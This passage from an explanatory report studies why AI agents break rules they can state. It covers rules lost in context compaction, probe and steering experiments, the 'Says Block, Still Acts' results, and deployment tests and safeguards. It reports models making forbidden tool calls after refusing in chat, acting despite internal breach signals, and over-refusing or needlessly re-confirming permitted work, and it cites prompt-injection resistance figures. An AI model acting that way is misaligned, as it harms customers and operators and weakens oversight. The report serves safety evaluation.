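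Across Chen's seven models and nine tasks, the breach rate was 0% when the rule was fully visible, 30% after the context was compacted into a summary, and 47% when the model had never received the rule. Breaches depended on both the model that wrote the summary and the model that acted on it, although Chen concludes that only the first matters. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With DeepSeek's summaries, the rate ranged from 33% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 93% for DeepSeek.

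Compaction raised breaches of company-specific rules by 50 points but breaches of general safety norms by only 6, probably because models also learn those norms in training. Breaches of a $100 limit on purchases, a rule much like the refund cap, rose by 43 points. Compaction did not increase breaches when company rules were in the system prompt, which the harness kept intact, but it increased them by 33 to 50 points when the rules were in a user's message, a memory file or a tool result.

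Summaries by stronger models also lose rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as instructions on what to build.

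Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 nevertheless got similar task scores whether compaction came early or late. After compaction, an agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but it can't recover a lost rule that appeared only in the conversation. A company that monitors only task success would therefore not notice the loss. Losing a rule doesn't always lead the agent to break it, though, since the agent may have no reason to do what the rule forbids.

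Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, keep a separate list of standing rules and add the list to every summary. This raised compliance on multiple-choice questions from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Agents with real tools might benefit less, since deletions still occurred in 13 sessions where the rule had been restated.

### Faults of the test and faults of the agent

A cause is a fault of the test if it exists only because the tester set up the two versions differently, and a fault of the agent if it would also affect the agent's real work. The agent includes the harness, so if a customer loses money because a summary left out the refund cap, the agent is at fault, even if the model follows every rule in its context.

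| Possible cause | What the tester should change | Sign that this is the cause | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general question paired with a specific task | Ask about the exact case in text | The answer changes before the model has tools | Test |
| Different verbs, or an order to act in one version only | Use the same request in both | The gap shrinks or disappears | Test |
| Tools that narrow what the model will do | Add harmless questions and permitted tasks | The model fails these too, often without a call | Agent |
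| A required output format | Switch the format off | Calls return, including permitted ones | Agent if the product uses the format, otherwise test |
| A rule lost in a summary | Search the summary, then restate the rule | Breaches begin after compaction and fall when the rule returns | Agent |
| A rule too far back in a long history | Pose the same decision early and late, without compaction | Obedience falls although the rule is still there | Agent |

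A better-matched test can close the gap between answers and actions without making the agent any safer. Suppose a tester asks about the refund cap in a new chat, then watches the agent overpay a customer after its history has been summarised. It would be fairer to ask the question in the same summarised conversation, where the model would probably get it wrong too. The gap would then shrink because the answer score fell, but the agent would still overpay customers.

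## Causes inside the model

A model can break a rule that is still in its prompt, even when the tester has matched the request to answer with the request to act and the harness allows the right response. The cause may then lie inside the model. Information about the rule may fade when the model starts to act, in which case repeating the rule could help. Or the information may remain available but have little influence on the action, so that the model may be able to recognise a breach and still commit it.

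### Reading and changing a model's internal state

A model converts each token of its prompt into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in each of its layers. Qwen3-32B, for example, has 64 layers and uses 5,120 numbers per token. Any information the model has computed about a refund request before it replies must be in these numbers. Outside researchers can usually examine activations only in open models, because they need access to the model itself and not just its replies.

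A probe is a simple formula that researchers train to predict something from the model's activations, such as whether a refund is forbidden. If it predicts well, the activations contain that information, but the model may not be using it. Researchers often report a probe's performance as an AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random forbidden case above a random permitted one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

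Researchers test whether the information affects the output by changing the activations. In steering, they find the direction in which activations differ between two kinds of prompt, then shift the activations along it. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known example, in which adding a "refusal direction" can make a model refuse even harmless requests, and removing it suppresses refusals of harmful ones. In patching, researchers copy an activation value from one run into another. For example, they might copy it from a chat in which the model refused into a task in which the model made the forbidden call, to see whether the model still makes the call.

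### Judging an action and choosing it

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, gave three open models the same workplace scenarios in two forms. In one, the model had to say whether a proposed action should be allowed or blocked. In the other, it had to give the next action, and the researchers scored its preference among several listed tool calls. They focused on actions that were technically possible but against policy, for instance because someone's consent or approval was missing. Gemma3-27B judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it in all 60 test scenarios. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B did so in 35 and Qwen3-32B in 16.

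The researchers trained probes on activations from the judgement prompts, then applied them unchanged to the action prompts. They removed telltale words such as "BLOCK" and tested the probes on kinds of scenario absent from the training data. The AUROC was 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral. These are the best results from any layer, so they somewhat overstate the probes' performance, but they are well above chance, which shows that the models had not lost the information when they chose an action.

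Next, the researchers built one steering direction that pushed the judgement towards "block" and another that pushed the preference away from the forbidden action. At the same strength, the first direction changed action preferences only 2.1% as much as the second in Qwen, 3.6% as much in Gemma and 1.0% as much in Mistral. In Gemma, it pushed the preference slightly towards the forbidden action. This ratio stayed below 11% at every strength they tried.

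Part of this difference is expected, because the researchers derived the action direction from the action preferences, so it should work best on them. The judgement direction's weak effect on action preferences is more informative, because the same direction reliably changed the models' judgements. A single direction could miss part of a judgement's influence, so the researchers also compared sets of 16 directions. At the layers where steering worked well, the judgement and action sets overlapped by about 1% to 3%, compared with 0.3% for random sets. Two action sets built from different halves of the data overlapped by 42% to 55%.

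The written verdict affected the models' action preferences much more than the activations behind it did. Putting "BLOCK" rather than "ALLOW" into the action prompt moved all three models away from the forbidden action, and by more than the action direction had moved them in the main steering experiment. In another test, each model gave a verdict and then chose an action, and the researchers swapped in activations from a version of the scenario with the opposite policy. In Mistral, ten of the 120 swaps changed the written verdict and strongly shifted the action preference, while the other 110 barely changed it. Only one swap changed the verdict in Qwen and none did in Gemma, so the result of this second test comes from Mistral alone.

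Chen and colleagues warn that better self-criticism may not be enough to make agents safe. Their results suggest it could still help if the harness shows the model its verdict when it chooses an action. In the refund case, the harness would ask the model whether a $180 payment is allowed and add the answer to the conversation before the next tool call. The verdict would also have to be right, since seeing "ALLOW" makes the model more likely to take the action.

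The experiments measure which actions the models prefer from a fixed list. The models did not write or carry out the calls, and a working agent can also choose an action not on the list, such as asking the user for approval. Gemma's result in all 60 scenarios therefore can't be used to estimate how often it would break such rules when working as an agent.

### A weaker refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues investigated why their five models made forbidden tool calls after refusing the same requests in chat. They measured how far each model's activations, just before each reply, lay along the direction that separates harmful from harmless chat requests. This "refusal signal" was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the models and about the same in Llama-3.1-70B. In all five, a weaker signal predicted a forbidden call, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86.

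If the weak signal were the main cause, restoring it should prevent the calls. The researchers patched in its value from the matching chat request, with these results:

| Model | Forbidden calls prevented | Model made no call | Model made a permitted call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 90% | 87% | 3% |
| Command R7B | 34% | 29% | 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 15% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 13% | 6% |
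| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 9% | 3% |

Patching prevented only a minority of the forbidden calls in four of the models, mostly by stopping the model from using any tool. Of the calls that the patched models still made, 80% to 96% were forbidden. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than which action it chooses. Gemma is an exception in the number of calls prevented, but it made forbidden calls in only 13% of the 300 runs before patching.

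Stronger steering had a similar drawback. In Qwen, the strongest steering that still left the output coherent reduced the rate of forbidden calls from 54% to 24%, but also reduced tool use on harmless requests from 66% to 48%. In Mistral and Llama, steering that stopped nearly all the forbidden calls also removed 87% to 90% of the calls on harmless requests, which is much the same as taking the tool away. Weaker steering worked better in Mistral, where it reduced forbidden calls from 27% to 17% without reducing calls on harmless requests.

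The signal also may not measure refusal in every model. Removing the direction made Command R, Mistral and Llama refuse fewer harmful chat requests, as expected, but it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. Tools did not weaken the signal in Llama, so a weaker signal can't explain the calls that Llama made after refusing in chat.

Rodríguez and colleagues kept the original request the same in chat and with tools, and used the model's activations to measure how harmful the request appeared. A probe trained on chats could still separate harmful from harmless requests when the model had tools, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91 across eight open models. Most models refused harmful requests in chat even when the harm signal was weak, but with tools they refused mainly when it was strong. Among the third of harmful requests with the weakest signals, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with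 tools than in chat.

This comparison assumes that a reading means the same thing in both settings, which is doubtful. The harm directions from the two settings had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 to 0.71, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But both studies found that a useful warning signal remained when the models had tools, and that the models often acted despite it.

Seeing tools made the models refuse less, even without an order to use them. In an intermediate condition, Rodríguez and colleagues showed eight models the tools but told them to answer in prose. Refusals fell in all eight, by 35% to 88% of the drop seen when the models were told to act. Part of that fall came from a line in the system prompt that still told the models to make tool calls. Without that line, the share was 23% to 62%.

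One possible explanation is that acting is the default once the prompt explains how to call tools. Gong and colleagues studied request verbs and found that requests for discussion activate internal features that suppress this tendency to act. They compare this suppression to refusal. If a refusal has to overcome the same tendency, a signal strong enough to produce "I can't help with that" in chat may be too weak to stop a tool call. Their experiments used ordinary requests, so this is untested for harmful ones.

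### Training refusals in text

If writing a refusal and withholding a tool call depend on the same internal process, training a model to do one should also change the other. Nawal and colleagues tested this with their seven small models and the tool for fetching web pages. They trained each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with normal answers. The training data contained no tool calls and none of the 296 harmful requests used in the test.

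In three models, the training carried over to tool calls. The rate at which they fetched the page for harmful requests fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 in Hermes-3-8B and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. All three still fetched the page for at least 94.9% of permitted requests. But before the training they had fetched it for 70% to 90% of harmful requests, so afterwards they would still have done so for roughly 28%, 30% and 51%, respectively.

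The results for the other four models are inconclusive because the training damaged their tool use. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool for permitted requests, Qwen2.5-7B repeated fragments of tool calls, and Llama-3.2-3B called the tool for only 80.7% of permitted requests. Each model had one training run, and all runs used the same settings, so a different training setup might have worked better.

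Steering supports a link between written refusals and harmful calls in three models. When the researchers steered activations towards written refusal, the rate of harmful calls fell by 71 points in Mistral-Nemo, 33 in Hermes-3 and 6 in Llama-3.1-8B. These models ranked in the same order in the training experiment. The rate of harmful calls rose by 12 points in Qwen2.5-7B. The other three models' responses did not allow a useful comparison.

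Mistral-Nemo had the strongest link in both experiments, but it also wrote a refusal alongside a harmful call more often than the other models did. A high rate of such contradictions therefore shows that the connection between refusing and calling often fails to stop the call, but it doesn't prove that the two are unconnected inside a model.

The decision to call the tool depended more on the operation the user requested, such as explaining how to produce something, than on the topic. In 147 of the harmful requests, Nawal and colleagues separately replaced the topic and the operation with neutral wording. They also removed details such as "step by step". Neutralising the operation raised the share of requests for which the models fetched the page by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the details. The operation also mattered most in GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5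 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, where its effect was 23 to 51 points.

The corresponding direction inside the open models explains less. Removing it increased calls on new harmful requests in four of the seven models, by only 2.0 to 9.5 points.

### Signals that a tool is needed

Research on unnecessary tool calls has found a similar mismatch in models that were given no rule to follow. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four small Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems with a calculator and factual questions with a search tool. They counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. The models were wrong about whether to use the tool in 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. For example, Qwen3-8B used the calculator for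 1,526 problems that it could solve reliably without one.

Probes on the model's activations could predict whether it needed the tool, especially in arithmetic. They could also predict whether it was about to call the tool. But the directions for needing the tool and for calling it were almost unrelated at the point where the model starts its reply. In a follow-up test on Llama-3.1-70B, their cosine similarity at that point was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that most of the errors arise between representing the need for the tool and acting on it.

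That conclusion depends on treating the probe's prediction as the model's own belief. The researchers trained the probe to predict the correct choice, so its predictions are bound to be fairly accurate, and most of the remaining errors will appear to come from the action. The probe may also rely on simple clues, such as the length of a calculation, that the model never uses to judge its own ability. The signal is still useful. When the researchers used it to force or block calls, Qwen3-8B's wrong choices in arithmetic fell from 41.6% to 9.4%.

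Asking the models directly whether they needed a tool produced much worse judgements and also changed what they did. Llama-3.1-8B searched for 27% of the 817 factual questions when it wasn't asked first. When asked, it answered that it didn't need to search for any of them, and then never searched. Across models and tasks, asking first changed the decision to call a tool in 18% to 49% of cases. As with the written "BLOCK", text already in the conversation influenced the action, even when that text was wrong.

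Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found an even clearer signal in six Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probes predicted, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, whether the model would fail without a tool. They used the probe to choose the first sentence of the model's reply, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%.

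Telling the models to reason about whether they needed a tool was less reliable. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because it described the tool call but did not produce a valid one. A tester who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had made the right choice.

### Errors in reaching a decision

The activation studies trace the problem to a gap between recognising something and acting on it. But *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) found almost no gap between a model's stated decision and its action. Three models played simulated Texas Hold'em, and some prompts told them to reason, write their decision on a labelled line, and then give the action in a format the game could read. The action contradicted the labelled decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

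A program that instead tried to extract the decision from the reasoning reported contradictions in 26.4% of cases for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini, but it often picked an option the model had only considered. A tester can therefore create a large gap just by misreading the model's decision.

More errors occurred between the reasoning and the decision. Wang had the models write down their estimated chance of winning, the chance at which a call breaks even, and a rule for choosing between folding, calling and raising. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning and needed 16.7% to break even. Under the rule it had just written, it should have raised, but it called because its hand had only "marginal strength". Haiku misapplied its own rule in 11.3% of its decisions, compared with 3.1% for DeepSeek, and Haiku's errors were almost always too cautious. In a separate comparison, telling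 Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut its rate from 13.9% to 6.8%.

These results fit with *Says Block, Still Acts*. The poker agents wrote their decision immediately before acting, so it was in their context when they produced the action. In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, the action prompt contained no verdict. The poker study also has no user pressing for a forbidden action and no rule that the model would have to refuse to break. It gives little reason to expect a refund agent to keep a promise made many messages earlier.

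In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) used a longer task to try to separate failing to understand a situation from failing to act on it. An agent manages an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and a supplier's health, affect its costs. Each week the agent reads noisy figures, writes down what it thinks is happening and places an order.

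The skill score compares the agent's total cost with two reference policies. One is a simple ordering rule that ignores the warning signs. The other is a statistical policy that sees the same figures as the agent, although it also knows the true probabilities of each problem:

skill = (cost of the simple rule − agent's cost) ÷ (cost of the simple rule − cost of the statistical policy)

A score of 0 therefore matches the simple rule and 1 matches the statistical policy. Four models each played 50 versions of the task in July 2026:

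| Model | Hidden problems identified | Average skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

The models identified problems about equally well, usually within a week, but their costs differed greatly. Grok and DeepSeek did worse on average than a rule that ignored every warning sign. When a canal closed for two weeks, DeepSeek fixed its freight rates for four weeks, paid for air freight, and ordered 80 more units, although it already had 117 on the way and sold about 20 a week.

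Deb and Krishnan also count how often a model ran out of stock in a week when it had correctly identified a problem. The rate was 24% to 34%, but it is a poor measure of failing to act because the shortage may come from an order placed weeks earlier, and the problems that models identify tend to be the severe ones. The two models with the worst skill scores had low rates, partly because they seem to have bought too much protection.

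STOCKTAKE does show that correctly naming a problem is not enough, but working out how much to order is itself difficult. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 identified congestion at the port and then ordered nothing, because it was relying on 104 units in transit, many of which were stuck in that congestion. Its action followed from its written reasoning, but the reasoning was wrong. Like Haiku's cautious call, this was an error in reaching the decision, so better planning would help more than a stricter link between decision and action.

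### What small models can show about frontier agents

Apart from the poker and stock studies, nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. It shows that a model can hold usable information about a rule or a need and still act against it. This happens in several model families and still occurs at 70 billion parameters, so a company has good reason not to assume that a frontier model will act on everything it can recognise.

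The effects varied widely among small models. Restoring the refusal signal prevented between 13% and 90% of forbidden calls, and steering towards refusal reduced harmful calls in some models but increased them in another. None of these figures can therefore be used to predict how a particular frontier model will behave.

Most of the activation experiments used models that replied directly, while frontier agents usually reason before they act. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that in reasoning models, both the activations and the written reasoning contribute to refusal. Steering the activations worked better when the model could rewrite its reasoning than when the reasoning stayed the same. Written reasoning may therefore make a model more likely to act on its judgement, much as a written verdict did in the smaller models. It doesn't always do so, since GPT-5.5 noted that a dismissal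 lacked the required authorisation and carried it out anyway.

Developers can examine the activations of their own frontier models, as Anthropic did in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to a summary by Failure-First, internal signals associated with rule-breaking were often active while the model took forbidden actions, even when its written reasoning gave no clear hint of rule-breaking. Another summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, describes a case in which a signal associated with guilt rose as the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them.

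These second-hand accounts suggest that a frontier model can also break a rule while its activations contain information about the breach. They don't show how often this happens, because part of the analysis used runs chosen for their unusually strong signals.

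## How to use the two scores when deciding on deployment

To decide what an agent may do, a company needs to know how often the agent breaks each rule, how much damage a breach would do, and what could prevent it. It doesn't need to know why the agent's model breaks rules.

### A procedure in six steps

1. List everything the agent can change, tool by tool, including what it can promise customers. A tool for updating orders may also be able to cancel them.
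2. Choose the score that matches each power. A written test is no substitute for an action score if the agent can send money.
3. Set a tolerable violation rate for each rule before seeing any results, based on how often the rule will apply and what one breach costs.
4. Test the complete agent, and include requests that it ought to carry out.
5. Restrict any power that fails the test, by removing the tool, limiting the values it accepts or requiring approval.
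6. Retest, because a restriction can block legitimate work or lead the agent to try another route, such as two $90 refunds.

The right score and the right restriction depend mostly on whether someone can undo the agent's mistakes.

| What the agent can do | Score to use | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Only answer | Answer score | Deploy if the rate of wrong answers is tolerable |
| Read records | Action score for access, answer score for disclosure | Give access only to the current customer's records |
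| Make reversible changes | Action score, plus the time it takes to notice a breach | Allow the changes, log them and check samples |
| Make irreversible changes | Action score, with attempts and effects counted separately | Require a check outside the model, and approval for large changes |

An agent that only answers can still cause financial losses, since businesses have had to pay for policies their chatbots invented. Read-only tools carry risks too. Opening a patient's file without permission is a breach even if the agent changes nothing, and an agent that fetches a web page may send customer data to an outside server in the URL.

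A change is reversible only if someone notices it in time. A wrong delivery address is easy to correct until the parcel leaves the warehouse. If a change is irreversible and a single violation could ruin the company, a good action score is not enough, because no number of test runs without a violation can show that the violation rate is zero.

### How many clean runs are enough

If a rule applies in every task, a 2% violation rate at 10,000 tasks a day means the agent breaks the rule 200 times a day. Even a 0.1% rate means ten violations a day.

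Showing that a rate is low takes more runs than many tests include. If an agent breaks a rule in a share *p* of runs, the chance of *n* independent runs without a breach is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the tester needs enough clean runs to make that chance 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For a rate below 1%, this takes 299 clean runs, and for a rate below 0.1% it takes 2,995.

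Showing with 95% confidence that an agent's violation rate is below 1% takes 299 runs if there are no breaches and 473 if there is one. The tester should fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good invalidates the 95% confidence level. The agent also needs a true violation rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% would complete 299 runs without a breach only 22% of the time.

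Repeated runs of the same request provide less evidence than runs of different requests, as they do when a tester measures the gap. If all runs of a request always give the same result, 300 runs of 60 requests with no failures show only that the failure rate is below about 5%.

### The refund agent in numbers

Suppose that 500 of the shop's 10,000 daily tasks are requests for refunds above $100 that no manager has approved. The shop is considering the first invented model from the matched pairs, which had an answer score of 95% and an action score of 57%. The shop would expect 25 unauthorised refunds a day based on the answer score, but it should expect 215 based on the action score. At $180 each, the refunds would total $38,700 a day instead of $4,500, although a manager would have approved some of them.

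The shop decides it can tolerate fewer than one unauthorised refund a day, or less than 0.2% of the 500. Showing this would take 1,497 runs without an unauthorised refund, and this model has no realistic chance of achieving that.

The shop therefore changes the refund tool to add up all the refunds on an order and reject any that would take the total above $100, unless a manager's approval for that order is on record. Since this is ordinary code, programmers can test it directly with cases such as a refund of exactly $100, two refunds of $90, and an approval that belongs to a different order.

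The shop still has to retest the agent. The model may attempt as many forbidden refunds as before, which is what happened in the GAP benchmark when the harness blocked models' calls. After a rejected call, it might ask a manager for approval or tell the customer the money is on its way. The shop also needs to check whether the agent still completes permitted refunds. If the shop handles 2,000 of these a day and the agent now completes 94% instead of 97%, 60 more customers a day don't get money they are owed.

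### What to do about each pattern of scores

When a model has a high answer score and a low action score, the company can let it explain the rules but should restrict its tools. For example, the model could draft a refund for an employee to issue. The company should also look for a fixable cause, such as a summary that left out the rule.

If the answer score is low and the action score is high, the company should first check that the agent acts at all. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. A small Gemma 4 model made only 0.33 changes to the bank's records per task, compared with 3.5 to 5.3 for the stronger models. In one run, it looked up the same customer 27 times and did nothing else. An agent that changes so little rarely breaks a rule about changes,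 but it is useless. If the agent completes permitted tasks, the company can let it act and have it send prewritten text whenever a customer asks about policy.

Low scores for both answering and acting suggest that the model doesn't understand the rule or doesn't give it enough weight. The company can rewrite the rule and test again, or use a different model. A check on the tool would prevent harmful actions, but customers would still get wrong answers and have requests rejected.

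A model can score high on both measures and still answer and act differently on the same item. Suppose that in 200 pairs, it follows the instruction both times in 180, only when answering in ten, and only when acting in ten. Both scores are 95%, but asking the model beforehand would not have caught any of the ten cases where it broke the instruction when acting. The company should repeat the runs. If the same requests go wrong each time, it can send those to a person. If the errors are random, it needs a check on every call.

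### What the remedies prevent and what they block

A check on the tool itself is the most reliable remedy for a rule that code can express, such as the refund cap. Restating the rule in the prompt takes less effort and often helps, but its effect on legitimate work is harder to predict.

Lim and colleagues tested a detailed way of restating the rules. They added three documents, known as skill files, to the prompt (about 4,600 tokens in total) to explain the bank's procedures and how to deal with customers. Without the files, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed a record before verifying the customer's identity in 41.7% of the 96 tasks. With them, it did so in 15.6%, but the share of tasks it completed also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6%.

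The drawback was much greater for some models in an experiment by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian. They gave seven models 144 simulated jobs in personnel and server administration. In 120 hazardous jobs, the agent should have stopped because something was missing, such as a necessary detail or the user's authorisation. The other 24 were permitted versions of similar jobs. A prompt that told the models when to stop raised the share of hazardous jobs in which each model stopped, to between 63% and 83%. The table shows how many of the 24 permitted jobs each model completed.

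| Model | No added rules | Rules in the prompt | Checks outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 | 20 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 1 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 2 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 15 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 | 16 | 20 |

With the rules in the prompt, GPT-4o and the two Claude models kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. Differences of two or three jobs mean little in such a small sample, but GPT-4o's drop from 19 jobs to one is too large to be chance.

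The checks outside the model ran before each tool call. Code looked for missing details and tried to confirm the current state of the system, and a separate GPT-4o model judged whether the user had authorised the action. These checks stopped 88% to 91% of the hazardous jobs. The remaining jobs didn't necessarily cause harm, since Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the shortfall to runs in which the agent refused on its own before reaching the check.

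Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 18 permitted jobs with checks and only six without any added rules, but the checks probably don't account for the whole increase. A check can stop a call but can't make a model attempt one it would otherwise avoid. The system prompt also differed between the conditions, which may account for much of the increase.

A stricter check on user approval stops more unauthorised actions but also rejects more genuine approvals. Code that looks for words such as "yes" or "confirm", for example, would reject "go ahead and delete the staging database". A model that judges the user's meaning makes fewer such mistakes, but it still has this trade-off.

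Where the company puts the check matters too. Lim and colleagues first tried a program that led the agent through fixed stages, with identity verification before any changes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still made unverified changes in 4.4% of tasks, compared with 4.3% without the program, because the program could be wrong about which stage the conversation had reached. The share of tasks the agent completed also fell from 46% to 20%. The researchers then applied the verification rule directly to the tools that change records. None of the 467 changes went through before verification, and the agent completed 49% of its tasks. The cost per task rose from $0.009 to $0.022.

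That zero is an effect rate, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rarely broke the rule to begin with. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the check leaves ordinary work intact, but it doesn't show how well an agent works when the check often stops it.

Human approval is useful for decisions that code can't make, such as whether a long-standing customer deserves an exception, though none of these experiments measured how often a busy manager catches a bad request. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that each request name the exact action and its details, so that a manager approves a $180 refund on a particular order instead of clicking through a general warning. The approval should also go directly from the manager to the harness, because agents can misread who approved what, as Claude Opus 4.8 did with the $7,500 item.

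The main drawback is the staff time required. At two minutes each, approving the shop's 500 large refunds would take managers almost 17 hours a day. Approving all 10,000 tasks would take 333 hours, and managers would probably stop reading the requests.

Explicitly giving an agent the option to quit can help when instructions are ambiguous. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks in which acting on a guess could do harm. A judge model rated safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling the agent only that it could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Listing the situations in which it must quit, such as when it needed more information to act safely, raised the score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

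In one example, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. When the agent is given only the option to quit, it notices the ambiguity but still sends the money to the first address. When it is also given the list of situations, it stops and asks which address to use.

The models behind these averages differed widely, and newer ones have since replaced them all. With the full list, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 with almost no loss of helpfulness. GPT-4o quit 58% and lost 0.31 points of helpfulness. Llama 3.1 8B never quit. The six proprietary models lost about 0.10 points of helpfulness on average. The overall figure understates this loss because most of the open models rarely quit and became slightly more helpful.

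The study used only tasks with ambiguities that might justify stopping, so it can't show how much legitimate work the instruction would block in a shop. An agent that quits 72% of those tasks might also quit when a customer is plainly owed $80, so the shop should test ordinary refunds before adding the instruction.

### Why a score belongs to the whole system

Tests of customer-service agents usually have another language model play the customer, and the choice of that model can change the result. Lim and colleagues measured how often two agents changed a record before verifying the customer's identity, with different models as the customer:

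| Agent | Simulated customer | Without skill files | With skill files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Flash | GPT-4o-mini | 32.0% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.4% | 11.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.7% | 11.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 15.6% |

The skill files seemed to prevent almost two-thirds of Qwen3.5-Flash's breaches when GPT-4o-mini played the customer. The benefit disappeared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in that role, because Qwen rarely broke the rule even without the files. Lim and colleagues think that GPT-4o-mini, the weaker simulator, handled the customer's side of the identity check badly, so more conversations reached a change before the agent had verified anyone. An earlier version of their study had counted Qwen as a second model that the files made safer.

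The files helped Qwen again when it had to search for the bank's documents itself instead of getting them in its prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still played the customer, and the files reduced the share of tasks with a breach from 14.6% to 3.1%. So whether the files help Qwen depends on both the simulated customer and how Qwen gets the documents.

A hidden software setting can affect a score just as much. When Lim and colleagues first ran three small models on their own computers, the default setting cut about two-thirds of each prompt, including the bank's policy and the tool descriptions. The software logged a warning but reported no error to the test. One model appeared to produce garbled output 79% of the time, but the problem disappeared once the researchers corrected the setting.

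Safeguards also vary between products that share a model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes them as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. A company can't assume that a refusal rate measured on one applies to the other.

In MultiVerse, the same harness helped one Claude model and hurt another, so a company should test the exact setup it plans to deploy and retest whenever it changes the model, harness, prompt, tools or documents. It should also use more than one simulated customer and compare their messages with those of real customers. If the violation rate triples when the simulator changes, the company should plan for the higher rate until it has data from real conversations.

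### What developers publish

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports chat and agent tests in separate tables. Both sets of tests use difficult cases modelled on real use, and the agent tests cover the model's actions as well as its final response. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across its safety tests and was better at avoiding harmful actions.

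The card also gives results for prompt injection, in which outside content such as a web page contains instructions meant to mislead the agent. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. At the new rate, about 21 of every 10,000 attacks would still succeed. The model scored 99.99% when users tried to override higher-priority instructions. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

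A company can't predict how many errors it will see by multiplying the error rates in the chat and agent tables by its number of tasks, because OpenAI chose cases that its earlier models handled badly and warns that the rates don't represent average traffic.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 also separates the two kinds of test, with harmful chat requests in one chapter and the malicious use of agents in another. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, working as a coding agent, refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. A company that does security work should check how often the new model refuses its legitimate requests before switching. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) also reports separate tests for single chat requests, using several thousand internal prompts, and for agent tasks, using the public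 AgentHarm test.

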